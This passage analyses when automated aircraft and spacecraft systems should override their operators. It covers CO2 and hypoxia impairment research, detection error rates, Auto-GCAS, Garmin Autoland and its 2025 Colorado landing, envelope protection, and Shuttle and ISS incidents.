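Satish and colleagues (2012), in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, exposed 22 people to carbon dioxide at 600, 1,000 and 2,500 parts per million in a room like an office. The three sessions lasted two and a half hours each and took place on one day, in an order that varied between groups. Participants took the Strategic Management Simulation, a computer test that scores nine aspects of decision making as they handle a developing situation. At 1,000 parts per million, they did moderately worse on six of the nine. At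 2,500, they did much worse on seven, with average scores 44 to 94 per cent lower than at 600. Their score for focused activity went up, which might mean they concentrated on details at the expense of the larger picture.

Carbon dioxide levels on the International Space Station are higher than those in this experiment, so its results would be worrying for crews if they held generally. Scully and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition in astronaut-like subjects*, therefore tested 22 people who resembled astronauts at the Johnson Space Center. Participants took the same simulation and several shorter cognitive tests at 600, 1,200, 2,500 and 5,000 parts per million. Neither they nor the staff running the tests knew which level was in use.

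On most measures of the simulation, participants did worse at 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 600, but at 2,500 and 5,000 they did about as well as at 600, or better. Carbon dioxide alone is unlikely to impair people at 1,200 parts per million and leave them unharmed at four times that level. Scully and colleagues suggested that the studies differed in the people they tested and in other, unrecognized sources of stress. They also called for longer exposures, because impairment might develop over weeks on a station and a test lasting a few hours would miss it.

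The second study is more relevant to the module because its participants were chosen to resemble a crew. It doesn't support a program that would discount the crew member's order because the carbon dioxide reading is 5,000. It also doesn't show that crews are safe at every concentration. Much higher concentrations cause confusion and eventually unconsciousness, and neither experiment tested levels close to those.

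The finding also affects how much harm a wrong closure could do. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. In a sealed module with 75 cubic metres of well-mixed air, that raises the concentration by roughly 300 parts per million an hour, so a healthy crew member would have many hours before the average level became dangerous. But the shutdown also stops the ventilation, and in weightlessness warm exhaled air does not rise away from the face. The concentration around her head could rise much faster than the average, and a sensor on the far wall might not detect it.

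### Can a machine detect impairment?

It takes several steps to get from a sensor reading to a finding that someone's judgement has failed. In a Japanese government project between 2004 and 2007, researchers recorded drivers' eye and head movements, blood flow in the ear lobe, temperature at the tip of the nose, pressure on the seat and use of the pedals. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, reports that seat pressure can show whether a driver's foot is ready to brake, and that frequent glances at the side mirror can show an intention to change lanes a couple of seconds in advance.

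Mental states were harder to detect. In some drivers the nose cools under a heavy mental workload, but it also cools when they are tense, so the researchers needed other signals to tell the two apart. Inagaki reports that no universal method exists and that designers have to tune the sensing to each individual. This is a serious problem for emergency landings, because a healthy pilot who objects to a machine taking control of his aircraft will be tense and working hard. A detector that classifies tension as impairment would override him for objecting.

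Blood oxygen seems a better signal because it is closer to the cause. A pulse oximeter estimates it by shining light through a fingertip, but the estimate can be too high. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the device showed 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in about 12 per cent of measurements from Black patients and about 4 per cent of those from white patients. Many of these patients had conditions that pilots do not have, so the exact rates may not apply in a cockpit. Still, a system that relied on the fingertip reading could miss hypoxia, and would probably miss it more often in pilots with darker skin. Even a correct reading would show only how much oxygen is in the blood, and people with the same level differ in how well they think.

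Another approach is to test what the person can do. Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, note that existing systems for detecting drowsy drivers tend to be unreliable. In their dual-control scheme, when the car is about to leave its lane, the system steers partly back and leaves the rest of the correction to the driver. If the driver does nothing within a limited time, the system treats that as evidence of drowsiness and completes the correction itself.

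This method is attractive because the evidence comes from the task itself, and the partial correction keeps the car safe during the test. An aircraft could do something similar by starting a gentle descent and asking the pilot to enter a particular altitude or put on an oxygen mask. A confused pilot would be less likely to pass this test by accident than one that accepts any key press. It would still test only whether he can follow an instruction, not whether he appreciates the danger.

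Research on cockpit assistants has started to include pilot incapacitation. Wen-Chin Li of Cranfield University and colleagues evaluated an "intelligent assistant" that could share tasks during an engine failure or when a pilot became incapacitated. Four professional pilots took part, in two groups. A study this small can show whether pilots find the design workable, but it is far too small to estimate how often the assistant would misjudge a pilot.

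The error rate matters more in flight than in most laboratory tests because a detector on an aircraft has to keep checking the pilot. Suppose, for illustration, that it checks once a minute and wrongly reports impairment in 1 per cent of checks. On a four-hour flight it makes 240 checks, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91 per cent.

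To limit false alarms to one flight in 10,000, the detector could make only about one such error in 2.4 million checks. Requiring several bad results in a row would help, but less than if errors were independent, because a loose sensor can keep producing bad results. By a common statistical rule, engineers would need about 7.2 million checks without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the detector met this limit, which would mean monitoring healthy pilots for 120,000 hours of flying. Missed detections are even harder to measure, because researchers can expose volunteers to thin air in a chamber but cannot induce strokes. A detector with a high false-alarm rate could still be useful if it only prompted the system to question the pilot, and an override would then need further evidence, such as low cabin pressure confirmed by a second sensor.

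## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

Three kinds of aircraft system already act without or against the pilot's command, and none of them tests whether the pilot's judgement is impaired. A ground-avoidance system on US fighters activates based only on the flight path and the terrain. Garmin's Emergency Autoland responds to lost cabin pressure, unstable flight or a long silence from the pilot. Flight envelope protection, which some airliners have had since the 1980s, limits what the pilot can command, whatever the pilot's condition.

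### A pull-up at the last moment

Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes make up 26 per cent of aircraft losses but 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The higher share of deaths is to be expected, because a pilot whose engine fails can eject, while one who has fainted cannot and one who has lost track of the ground sees no reason to.

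The system repeats the same few steps throughout a flight:

1. It locates the aircraft by GPS and, as AFRL describes, scans a stored map of the terrain around and ahead of it.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. If that path comes too close to the ground, it warns the pilot.
4. If the pilot does not respond, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes everything on board feel five times its normal weight.
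5. Once the flight path is safe, it returns control to the pilot.

A rough calculation shows how much height the last step needs. An aircraft that dives at angle γ and speed *v*, and then pulls *n* times normal weight with its wings level, loses this much height before it stops descending:

Δh = (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

Here *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, and the formula assumes the speed stays constant. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 450 metres of altitude during a 5 g pull. It loses another 177 metres for every second before the pull begins. If it is upside down and needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, the recovery has to start about 715 metres above the ground.

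A pilot who needs two seconds to react to a warning would have to receive it about 350 metres higher still. At that height, many pilots would be about to pull up anyway, so a warning early enough to be useful will often be unnecessary. The automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time.

This fits the designers' priorities, which Hobbs and Li reported were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Taken literally, this ranking means that the system should sometimes let a collision happen, for example when it could prevent one only by interrupting many safe flights in which fighter pilots were deliberately flying close to the ground.

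Auto-GCAS takes control for a few seconds and needs no action from the pilot, but Lockheed Martin says the pilot can cancel the recovery with an override function. The system can therefore save a pilot who is unconscious, distracted or disoriented, but it cannot prevent a deliberate crash.

In the best-known Auto-GCAS save, the system had control only briefly. A student training with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron passed out from high g-forces, and his F-16 headed for the ground. Auto-GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Major Aaron George, a test pilot from the squadron that tested the system, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 when their jet, which had no such system, hit the ground.

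There is no reasonable objection to overriding an unconscious student. A disoriented pilot, however, may be steering towards the ground while believing he is climbing, so the system has to block an unsafe action as well as supply a missing one. Even so, the conflict is over a physical fact that the system can usually check better than he can, and it lasts only seconds.

### How many pilots it has saved

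Lockheed Martin credits Auto-GCAS with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The counts differ by one pilot and one aircraft, which a single-pilot save included only in Lockheed Martin's count would explain. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher than both.

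These saves are better evidence than most claims of prevented accidents. The system acts only after an attentive pilot would have pulled up, so each genuine activation gives strong reason to think the pilot was not going to. Some doubt remains because a pilot who pulls up late may still avoid a crash, and because the organizations that publish the counts also built the system.

AFRL also claims that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The number of saves cannot confirm that figure without the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, including any whose pilots had cancelled the recovery or switched the system off.

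Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in tests before the system entered service, an F-16 made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flying, or roughly 11 an hour, some of them among the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. If every recovery had worked, engineers could have been 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in such conditions was below about 1 in 530. But test crews deliberately aim at mountains, so their flights are much weaker evidence of how often the system would interrupt a pilot who did not need it.

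Most pilots of the F-35 fighter will probably never need the system. The F-35 program office expected it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet, which Lockheed Martin puts at more than 3,200 aircraft. That is about one prevented collision for every 120 aircraft.

### How Autoland starts, lands and stops

Autoland keeps control until the aircraft has stopped on a runway, so it has to make decisions that Auto-GCAS does not, such as where to land. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists three situations in which Autoland can also start by itself: the cabin loses pressure, the pilot does nothing for a long time, or the aircraft flies so unsteadily that the autopilot has to hold it level.

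Garmin's stability system first pushes back against the pilot's controls, a soft protection. If the pushback continues for long, the autopilot returns the aircraft to level flight, according to Garmin. Autoland takes over only if the pilot then fails to respond.

For the twin-engine King Air, King Air Magazine gives the timings of the other two:

| Trigger | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Nobody touches the avionics for 20 minutes | A message appears. After a minute it turns amber and a chime sounds. After another 30 seconds it turns red and Autoland starts. |
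| The aircraft is above 20,000 feet and the cabin pressure falls to the equivalent of 12,500 feet | The autopilot turns 90 degrees left, reduces power and descends to 15,000 feet. If the crew does nothing for one minute after levelling off, Autoland starts. |

Other aircraft have different settings. The Civil Aviation Authority gives a delay of up to ten seconds after someone presses the button and two minutes for an automatic start, so that the pilot can cancel a mistaken activation.

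A twenty-minute inactivity timer would be far too slow for a pilot short of oxygen, since useful consciousness at 25,000 feet lasts only three to five minutes. The pressure trigger covers that case. The timer is more useful for something like a stroke, when cabin pressure is normal and the autopilot is holding a steady course. At 280 knots, the aircraft would cover about 100 nautical miles before Autoland started. Even with plenty of fuel, that delay matters a great deal if the pilot needs a hospital. A shorter timer would get help sooner but would interrupt healthy pilots on quiet flights.

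The descent to 15,000 feet is also a compromise. King Air Magazine notes that this altitude clears every mountain in the continental United States, but a pilot without a mask is still short of oxygen there. In the experiments on mild hypoxia, participants made more procedural errors even at much lower altitudes.

Once Autoland starts, it sets the transponder to the emergency code 7700, broadcasts a Mayday and notifies Garmin by satellite. It then flies straight ahead for 25 seconds unless terrain is close. The FAA says this gives controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way.

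Autoland looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It needs a runway with a published satellite-guided approach, and it ranks the candidates by weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower. It is unlikely to choose a government airfield or an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. Avoiding these airports keeps a disabled aircraft off some of the busiest runways, but it may also rule out the nearest long one. This tradeoff between the people on board and the people an airport closure would affect was made years before the emergency.

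Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, Autoland switches to the tower's frequency and repeats its announcement every 90 seconds. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, uses a radio altimeter to time the last part of the landing, and brakes to a stop. On a King Air, the engines shut down once the aircraft slows below five knots. The aircraft stays on the runway, which then has to close.

The Civil Aviation Authority lists many limitations of Autoland, some of them serious. The system cannot detect other aircraft or follow the instructions of a collision-avoidance system, and it may land against the direction of other traffic. It will land even if the runway is blocked, and older software versions may choose a closed runway. The FAA adds that Autoland does not follow controllers' instructions, and that if it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal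 returns.

Controllers can manage most of these dangers if they clear the area in time. Still, a needless landing puts people outside the aircraft at some risk, and *W*, the harm from a wrong override, has to include that risk. The landing is easily worth the risk when the pilot really is short of oxygen.

### Refusing the landing

The pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on the panel. If a passenger starts the landing over the pilot's objection, the pilot can cancel it.

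In the constructed landing case, the pilot could press the disconnect button and continue to his destination. Autoland would return control to him whether the pressure gauge was faulty or he was too confused to understand it. The designers have in effect assumed that a pilot who can find the button is fit to fly. A fainting pilot will be unable to press it, but a hypoxic one may well manage to, because pressing a familiar button takes very little judgement.

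Requiring a second action would make cancelling harder for the pilot. After a confirmed loss of pressure, for example, the system could let him stop the landing immediately but continue the descent until he had put on a mask. This would give the machine more authority, but only for a few minutes and only over the decision where his judgement is least reliable. If the pressure sensor were wrong, it would also keep a healthy pilot in an unwanted descent, so the system would need a second sensor. It would also need a way to break off the descent if the aircraft were heading towards terrain or traffic.

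### The King Air landing in Colorado

Autoland's first real emergency landing was an unusual test of the system. The fullest account is *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), from the business-aviation news outlet AIN.

On 20 December 2025, two pilots left Aspen, Colorado, in a King Air B200 with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and they put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to the south-east of it and landed on runway 30 Right. Nobody was hurt.

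On the way, an automated voice reported "pilot incapacitation" to the tower and said the aircraft would land in 19 minutes. The controller assumed the aircraft had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held back other traffic. The airport closed for the landing.

Both pilots were conscious throughout. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, said they left the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

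This account comes from a company with an obvious interest in presenting its crew's inaction as a decision. The aircraft's flight to Oklahoma City the next day does support the pressurization fault, because it flew at 11,000 feet, low enough to do without a pressurized cabin. It is harder to check from outside whether the pilots chose to leave Autoland on, and cockpit data would help. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the FAA was investigating and that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, was still gathering information to decide whether to investigate too.

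If the company's account is right, the override was justified because the danger was real and the pilots accepted Autoland's help, but the system wrongly identified them as incapacitated. When a crew does nothing for a minute after the descent, Autoland cannot distinguish two unconscious people from two who have agreed to leave the controls alone, so it broadcasts the same recorded phrase in both cases.

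The crew could not easily correct the mistake. AvBrief's *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* reports that with Autoland engaged, the crew could not leave the emergency frequency to talk to air traffic control. The Civil Aviation Authority also says that anything an occupant transmits goes out on that frequency. Another pilot in the area heard someone on it, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that they had lost cabin pressure, but the tower was hearing the announcement of pilot incapacitation on its own frequency. The Civil Aviation Authority had told controllers to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland activates, so believing the announcement was the correct response.

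This time the false diagnosis did little more than close an airport and trigger an unnecessary emergency response. The consequences could be worse if controllers diverted help from another aircraft, or if the pilots had something urgent to tell the tower. A "pilot conscious" button that changed the announcement and released the radio would fix most of the problem.

The company also complained mildly that the emergency systems were all-or-nothing. The pilots might have liked the systems to fly while they handled the radio and chose the airport, but they could only accept everything or disconnect it all. A crew in that position may keep an automatic landing it partly disagrees with, because the alternative is hand-flying through icy cloud with a mask on. The pilots' decision to leave the systems running is therefore weak evidence that they approved of everything the systems did.

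### One landing in 2,500 aircraft

Autoland has spread quickly. The Civil Aviation Authority counted more than 800 new aircraft with the system in mid-2024, and AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) put the number above 2,000 in June 2026. Walsh's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) reported that it had passed 2,500 by October, on more than 15 models. Nearly 250 of these aircraft received the system as a retrofit.

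Four more models gained certification in 2026. The HondaJet Elite II, certified in February, was the first twin-engine jet with the system, and the Embraer Phenom 300EV followed. The Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a turboprop, gained US and European approval in September (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). The last was another turboprop, the Epic E1000 AX, which has several activation buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Garmin expects to add three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali in 2027. A competitor, Skyryse, plans a version for helicopters as well as aeroplanes, but it is still in development (AVweb, *Skyryse Plans 'Universal' Autoland for Helicopters, Airplanes*).

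*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the Colorado landing was still the only recorded real-world activation in mid-October 2026. By that count, Autoland has never landed an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated, which is what it was built to do. Garmin's tests and demonstrations suggest that it can, but the success in Colorado adds little statistical evidence, because a system that failed half the time would also have had an even chance of succeeding on its first landing.

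The absence of other landings is more informative. If the fleet grew steadily between the published counts, it has accumulated somewhat over 5,000 aircraft-years. An unwanted automatic landing would be hard to hide because it involves a Mayday call and closes the runway, so needless activations that end in a landing seem to be rare. Those that pilots cancel after a few seconds could be much more common without anyone outside Garmin hearing of them.

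### Hard limits at Airbus, heavy controls at Boeing

Flight envelope protection takes less control from the pilot than Autoland does, since it limits individual commands and leaves the pilot in charge of the flight. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers can check each of the pilot's commands against the envelope before sending it to the control surfaces.

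The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full flight envelope protection. If the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only as far as is safe. Under normal conditions the pilot cannot override this limit with the sidestick. The crew can exceed it by selecting a different control mode, but few pilots would have time to do that in a dive.

Boeing instead chose soft protection for its 777, which lets the pilot override the computer. The controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

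Airbus's main argument for hard limits is that they let pilots use all of the performance an aircraft has. An airliner's structure has a design limit of about 2.5 g, and very few airline pilots have ever felt that much. A pilot who is trying to miss a mountain without protection may pull too gently for fear of stalling or breaking something. With protection he can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers will find the limit for him. The captain who landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 was able to hold the stick fully back near the water without risking a stall. (The protection also kept the aircraft slightly below the steepest nose angle it could have reached, so its help was not entirely free.)

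The argument for soft limits starts from emergencies in which pilots need to exceed the limits set by an aircraft's designers. In one example from the ethical debate, a Boeing 747 crew pulled an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, while recovering from a dive over the Pacific. In 1994, the crew of a FedEx DC-10 maneuvered violently to keep an attacker off balance, a reason for exceeding limits that designers could hardly have anticipated.

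The formula for the fighter's pull-up can give a rough idea of what is at stake in a dive. For an airliner at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive:

| Strength of the pull | Height lost |
|---|---|
| 1.5 g, by a hesitant pilot | about 970 metres |
| 2.5 g, at the design limit | about 350 metres |
| 5.5 g, as in the 747 | about 120 metres |

On these assumptions, hesitating adds about 620 metres to the altitude lost, and obeying the limit adds about 230. The hard limit is fatal only if the ground is closer than 350 metres, the pilot would have been willing to pull past the limit, and the aircraft would have held together. Hesitation seems much more likely than that combination. Pilots can also overreact. In 2001, an American Airlines crew broke the tail fin off an Airbus A300 with excessive rudder inputs, and a limit on the rudder could have prevented the crash.

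A better argument for Boeing's approach is that the computer may be working from false data. In 2008, a faulty data unit made a Qantas Airbus pitch down in normal flight. The height calculation doesn't help a pilot when the computer is using the wrong angle for the aircraft. A pilot who can overpower the protection can at least correct the error, if the force required is within human strength. Boeing departed from this approach in the 737 MAX, whose automatic nose-down system contributed to two crashes.

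Airbus partly answers the objection by dropping protections when its computers detect that the sensors disagree. That avoids an override based on bad data, but it removes the protection when the crew is already struggling. Air France 447 lost its stall protection this way in 2009, and its crew then stalled the aircraft without realizing it.

Accident totals for the two makers cannot settle the dispute, because airlines fly their aircraft on different routes, with different training and maintenance, and crews seldom reach the edge of the flight envelope in either. The case for hard limits is strongest where several independent sensors agree and physics sets the limit. Where the sensor readings are doubtful, the pilot should be able to override the limit. A design could do both by making the limit harder to override as the evidence for it improves, though pilots would then have to keep track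 of which kind of limit was in force.

None of these systems would help in the landing case. The pilot is flying straight and level, well inside the flight envelope, and the only problems are his course and the air he is breathing.

### What service records leave out

The published record of these systems consists mostly of saves. To judge whether a system prevents more harm than it causes, a designer also needs to know how often it intervened needlessly. If Auto-GCAS had made 12 needless pull-ups in service alongside its 12 saves, half of its activations would have been right. With 1,200 needless pull-ups, about 1 per cent would have been right, and the system would be worth having only if a needless pull-up did less than a hundredth of the harm of a crash. That might still be true, since most needless pull-ups only annoy the pilot and spoil an exercise. But a designer who knows only the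 number of saves cannot distinguish between these two cases.

When a system takes control needlessly and the pilot cancels it, the event can easily go unrecorded, because it leaves no wreckage and the pilot may regard it as a nuisance and carry on. It is still a wrong override and should be recorded as one. If the system was about to cause serious harm, the event should also be recorded as a rescue by the pilot.

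Safety reporting generally does a poor job of recording pilots' rescues. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk to flight-test crews, Joslin argued that the standard reporting systems are organized around errors and failures. A free-text comment may mention that a pilot saved the aircraft, but investigators have no standard way to collect and count such comments. The exceptions are spectacular rescues, such as the Hudson River landing, which was made into a film.

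He proposed a scale that uses a few yes-or-no questions to give each intervention a numerical rating, much as test pilots already rate how an aircraft handles. To test it, he searched voluntary reports in a US safety database for words related to automation and intervention. He excluded cases in which pilots had corrected their own or each other's mistakes, so that the remaining cases would show people compensating for a machine or an unforeseen situation.

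The method has weaknesses, most of which Joslin acknowledged. Nobody checks whether the reports are accurate, and people choose what to report. The collection can therefore show what kinds of rescue happen, but not how often. It is still better than having only the errors, because comparing pilots' mistakes with machines' saves will make almost any override look like a good idea.

Makers could collect better evidence on wrong overrides fairly cheaply. Autoland already notifies Garmin by satellite when it activates, so the company should be able to count the activations that pilots cancelled and ask them why. Someone who had no part in building Auto-GCAS could classify each of its recoveries as needed, needless or doubtful. Makers would also need to log separately any warnings that a pilot dismisses before the system takes control. Even a few hundred such cases would be more informative about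 wrong overrides than another dozen saves.

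## Spaceflight cases: aborts, engine shutdowns and sealed modules

### Locks against a disturbed mind

Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. His spacecraft, Vostok 1, flew automatically, and its builders had locked the manual controls. Isachenkov (2011) quotes Oleg Ivanovsky, who oversaw its construction, on the "wild fears" that a man might lose his mind in weightlessness. Gagarin would have had to enter a three-digit code to take command.

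Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program* disputes the common view that doctors were responsible for the lock. The leading physician wanted to give Gagarin more to do, while the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, wanted him to look at the equipment and touch nothing. Nine days before the flight, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked whether a cosmonaut would stay psychologically stable in orbit, and Korolev had to give his personal assurance. Korolev's caution may therefore have had as much to do with politics as with medicine.

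The manual controls could only turn the spacecraft to the right angle and fire the braking rocket. Gagarin would have needed both functions to get home if the automatic system failed, so the designers could not leave them out. They considered sending the code by radio in an emergency, but settled on putting it in a sealed envelope in the cabin. According to Castanet Kamloops, the theory was that anyone who could enter the code must be sane enough to fly.

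This is a poor test of decision-making capacity. It would have stopped a man hitting switches at random, but not one who was calm and deluded, because he could still open an envelope and copy three digits. Two colleagues also independently told Gagarin the code before launch, to save him time in a real emergency. They evidently thought a delay was a bigger danger than madness. The automatic system worked and Gagarin never needed the code, so the flight did not show whether the lock was a good idea.

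Four years later, the crew of Voskhod 2 did need manual control. Because of an error in its mathematical model, the automatic system classified the orientation engines as faulty and shut them down. The braking rocket would not fire unless the spacecraft was correctly oriented. Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov had plenty of time to discuss this with ground control, which ordered them to orient the spacecraft by hand.

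The designers had given little thought to that possibility. They had moved the sight and the hand controller to the left of the commander's seat to make room for new equipment, so Belyayev had to lie across both seats while Leonov held him in place. The two men then lost 30 or 40 seconds getting back to their seats before firing the rocket. A spacecraft in low orbit covers nearly 8 kilometres a second, so that delay alone moved the landing by roughly 250 to 300 kilometres. They came down in a forest and spent two nights in the snow. The crew had been right and the automatic system wrong, but the crew nearly failed because the controls were so badly placed.

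The Americans worried about the Space Shuttle's side hatch, which opened outwards. Brewster Shaw, who commanded STS-61-B in 1985, told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (2002) that in orbit one turn of a handle would have let out all the air and the crew with it.

Earlier that year, a scientist named Taylor Wang had asked for time during another Shuttle flight to repair his instrument, and the ground had refused. He then said that he was not coming back. In Wang's own account, which Pearlman (2008) quotes, NASA had a psychologist ask the rest of the crew about him. His commander, Bob Overmyer, replied that Wang was only depressed and wanted to fix his experiment. NASA gave him the time, and he got the instrument working. Overmyer had trained and lived with Wang, which is better evidence about a person's mind than anything the ground could measure. (He also reportedly put duct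 tape on the hatch.)

Shaw padlocked the hatch on his own flight because he did not know one of the crew, Rodolfo Neri Vela, very well. Neri Vela had said nothing alarming, and Shaw later called him "a great guy". Bryan O'Connor, Shaw's pilot on that flight, took the same precaution when he commanded STS-40 in 1991. The NASA astronauts on board had the combination, but the two visiting scientists did not. O'Connor later wondered whether this had been bad judgement, because it showed two people who had trained with the crew for two years that their colleagues did not trust them.

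Cowing (2007), in *The Curious Use of Combination Locks By NASA During Space Shuttle Missions*, objected that the scientists might have needed to open the hatch themselves if the people with the combination had been busy or incapacitated. He also asked why NASA had not fixed the hatch for every flight if it was so easy to open. Leslie (1998), in *Crew member goes beserk?*, recalled that his own commander chose to fly without the lock.

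Cowing's second point is the stronger one. Nobody in a pressurized cabin in orbit has a good reason to open the hatch, so blocking it does almost no harm, whoever is trying to open it. A lock on every flight would have protected against a distressed astronaut, a confused one and an accidental bump, without anyone having to judge an astronaut's state of mind. The lock becomes dangerous only when the crew might have to get out quickly, and Shaw removed his padlock before the descent.

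### The engine shutdown on STS-51-F

The first attempt to launch the Shuttle Challenger on mission STS-51-F was on 12 July 1985. The engines had already lit when the computers shut all three down because a coolant valve on one of them was closing too slowly. A shutdown on the launch pad mainly causes delay, so it would have done little harm even if the valve had been working.

Challenger left the ground on 29 July. Each engine had its own controller, which read two temperature sensors on a high-pressure fuel pump. An overheating pump could explode, so the controller would shut the engine down if the temperature passed a fixed limit. It could also discard a reading that was too extreme to be real, as when a sensor's wire had broken. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) gives the sequence:

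| Time after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min 0 s | Engine 1: sensor A begins to fail, and its reading drifts |
| 3 min 41 s | Engine 1: sensor B fails |
| 5 min 43 s | Engine 1: sensor A passes the limit, and the controller shuts the engine down |
| 8 min 13 s | Engine 3: sensor B passes the limit |
| 8 min 16 s | Engine 3: sensor B's reading becomes too extreme to be real |
| 9 min 42 s | The two remaining engines cut off |

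There was almost certainly nothing wrong with engine 1. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) explains that a hot pump would have changed the position of a valve and the pressures in the engine, and neither had changed. The failing sensor drifted slowly, so its reading was high enough to trigger a shutdown but not high enough for the controller to discard it. The engine had depended on one bad sensor for the two minutes between sensor B's failure and the shutdown.

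Challenger had enough speed to reach a low orbit on its two remaining engines, though it might not have if the first had stopped even a few seconds earlier. Losing a second engine would have been much worse, because by then the crew could no longer cross the Atlantic to the emergency runway in Spain and also dispose of the external fuel tank safely. They had to reach orbit, which required both remaining engines.

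Jenny Howard, the flight controller watching the engines, now saw the same kind of sensor failing on engine 3. Three of the six temperature sensors were already bad. She called for "limits to inhibit", meaning the crew should stop the engine controllers from shutting down an engine because of a high temperature reading. The flight director repeated the call, and the astronaut who spoke to the crew passed it on.

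The threshold from the formal models shows why this was sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploding pump does 100 units of harm and a needless shutdown does 5 while three engines are running. The controller should then shut an engine down if the chance of real overheating exceeds about 5 per cent. With only two engines left, a needless shutdown might also kill the crew, so it too does 100 units of harm and the threshold rises to 50 per cent, but the controller's limit stayed the same. Howard's advantage was knowing that the crew had no safe alternative to orbit, which the engine controllers did not take into account.

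It is less clear that Howard saved the Shuttle. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, cautioned at the time that nobody could easily know whether the sensor would have caused engine 3 to shut down. NASA first reported that engine 3's remaining sensor seemed to be behaving like the ones that had failed on engine 1. The mission report, published a month later, records that this sensor stayed within its limits, so the controller would probably have left the engine running. Howard could not have known that, and her decision was right on the evidence she had.

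According to the Shuttle's *Contingency Abort Training Manual*, the main computers would not recognize a second failed engine until the crew pressed that engine's shutdown button, whether the limits were on automatic or inhibited. Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned and raised it with extra engine burns. The mission went well enough for NASA to extend it by a day.

### Sealing a module in practice

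The International Space Station has three kinds of emergency alarm: fire, rapid loss of pressure and toxic atmosphere. The software responds mainly by stopping fans, closing valves and cutting power to some equipment. In a fire, it stops the ventilation, because a flame in weightlessness needs moving air to bring it oxygen. If the pressure drops quickly, it closes valves that vent gas into space, in case one of them is the leak. If the air may be toxic, it stops modules from exchanging air. The crew then handles most of the response, using masks, extinguishers and portable instruments.

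The crew also closes the hatches by hand, so the program in the constructed module case has a power that the real station's software lacks. Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018) found in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* that today's station relies heavily on both the crew and ground control to manage leaks and other emergencies, and that the crew often does the sensing and sampling.

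The best-known test of this arrangement was a false alarm. The station's external cooling loops contain poisonous ammonia, and heat exchangers separate them from the water loops inside the American segment. On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated that ammonia might be leaking into the water. The six crew members put on masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia in its cooling system, and shut the hatch.

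Terry Virts, one of the crew, later said that controllers first told the astronauts the alarm was false. Then they saw signs that could mean a real leak, including rising cabin pressure, and ordered an evacuation. They switched off non-essential equipment in the American segment while they studied the data. After some hours they concluded that there had been no leak and traced the alarm to a fault in a computer relay box. About 11 hours after the alarm, astronauts wearing masks went back in, sampled the air and found no ammonia.

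The evacuation was not a mistake, even though it turned out to be unnecessary. It set work back half a day and caused some worry. If that is a thousandth as bad as leaving a crew to breathe ammonia, evacuating does less harm than staying whenever the chance of a leak is above about 0.1 per cent. The harm was this small because everybody was on the safe side of the hatch before it closed, and because there was time to argue about the sensors afterwards.

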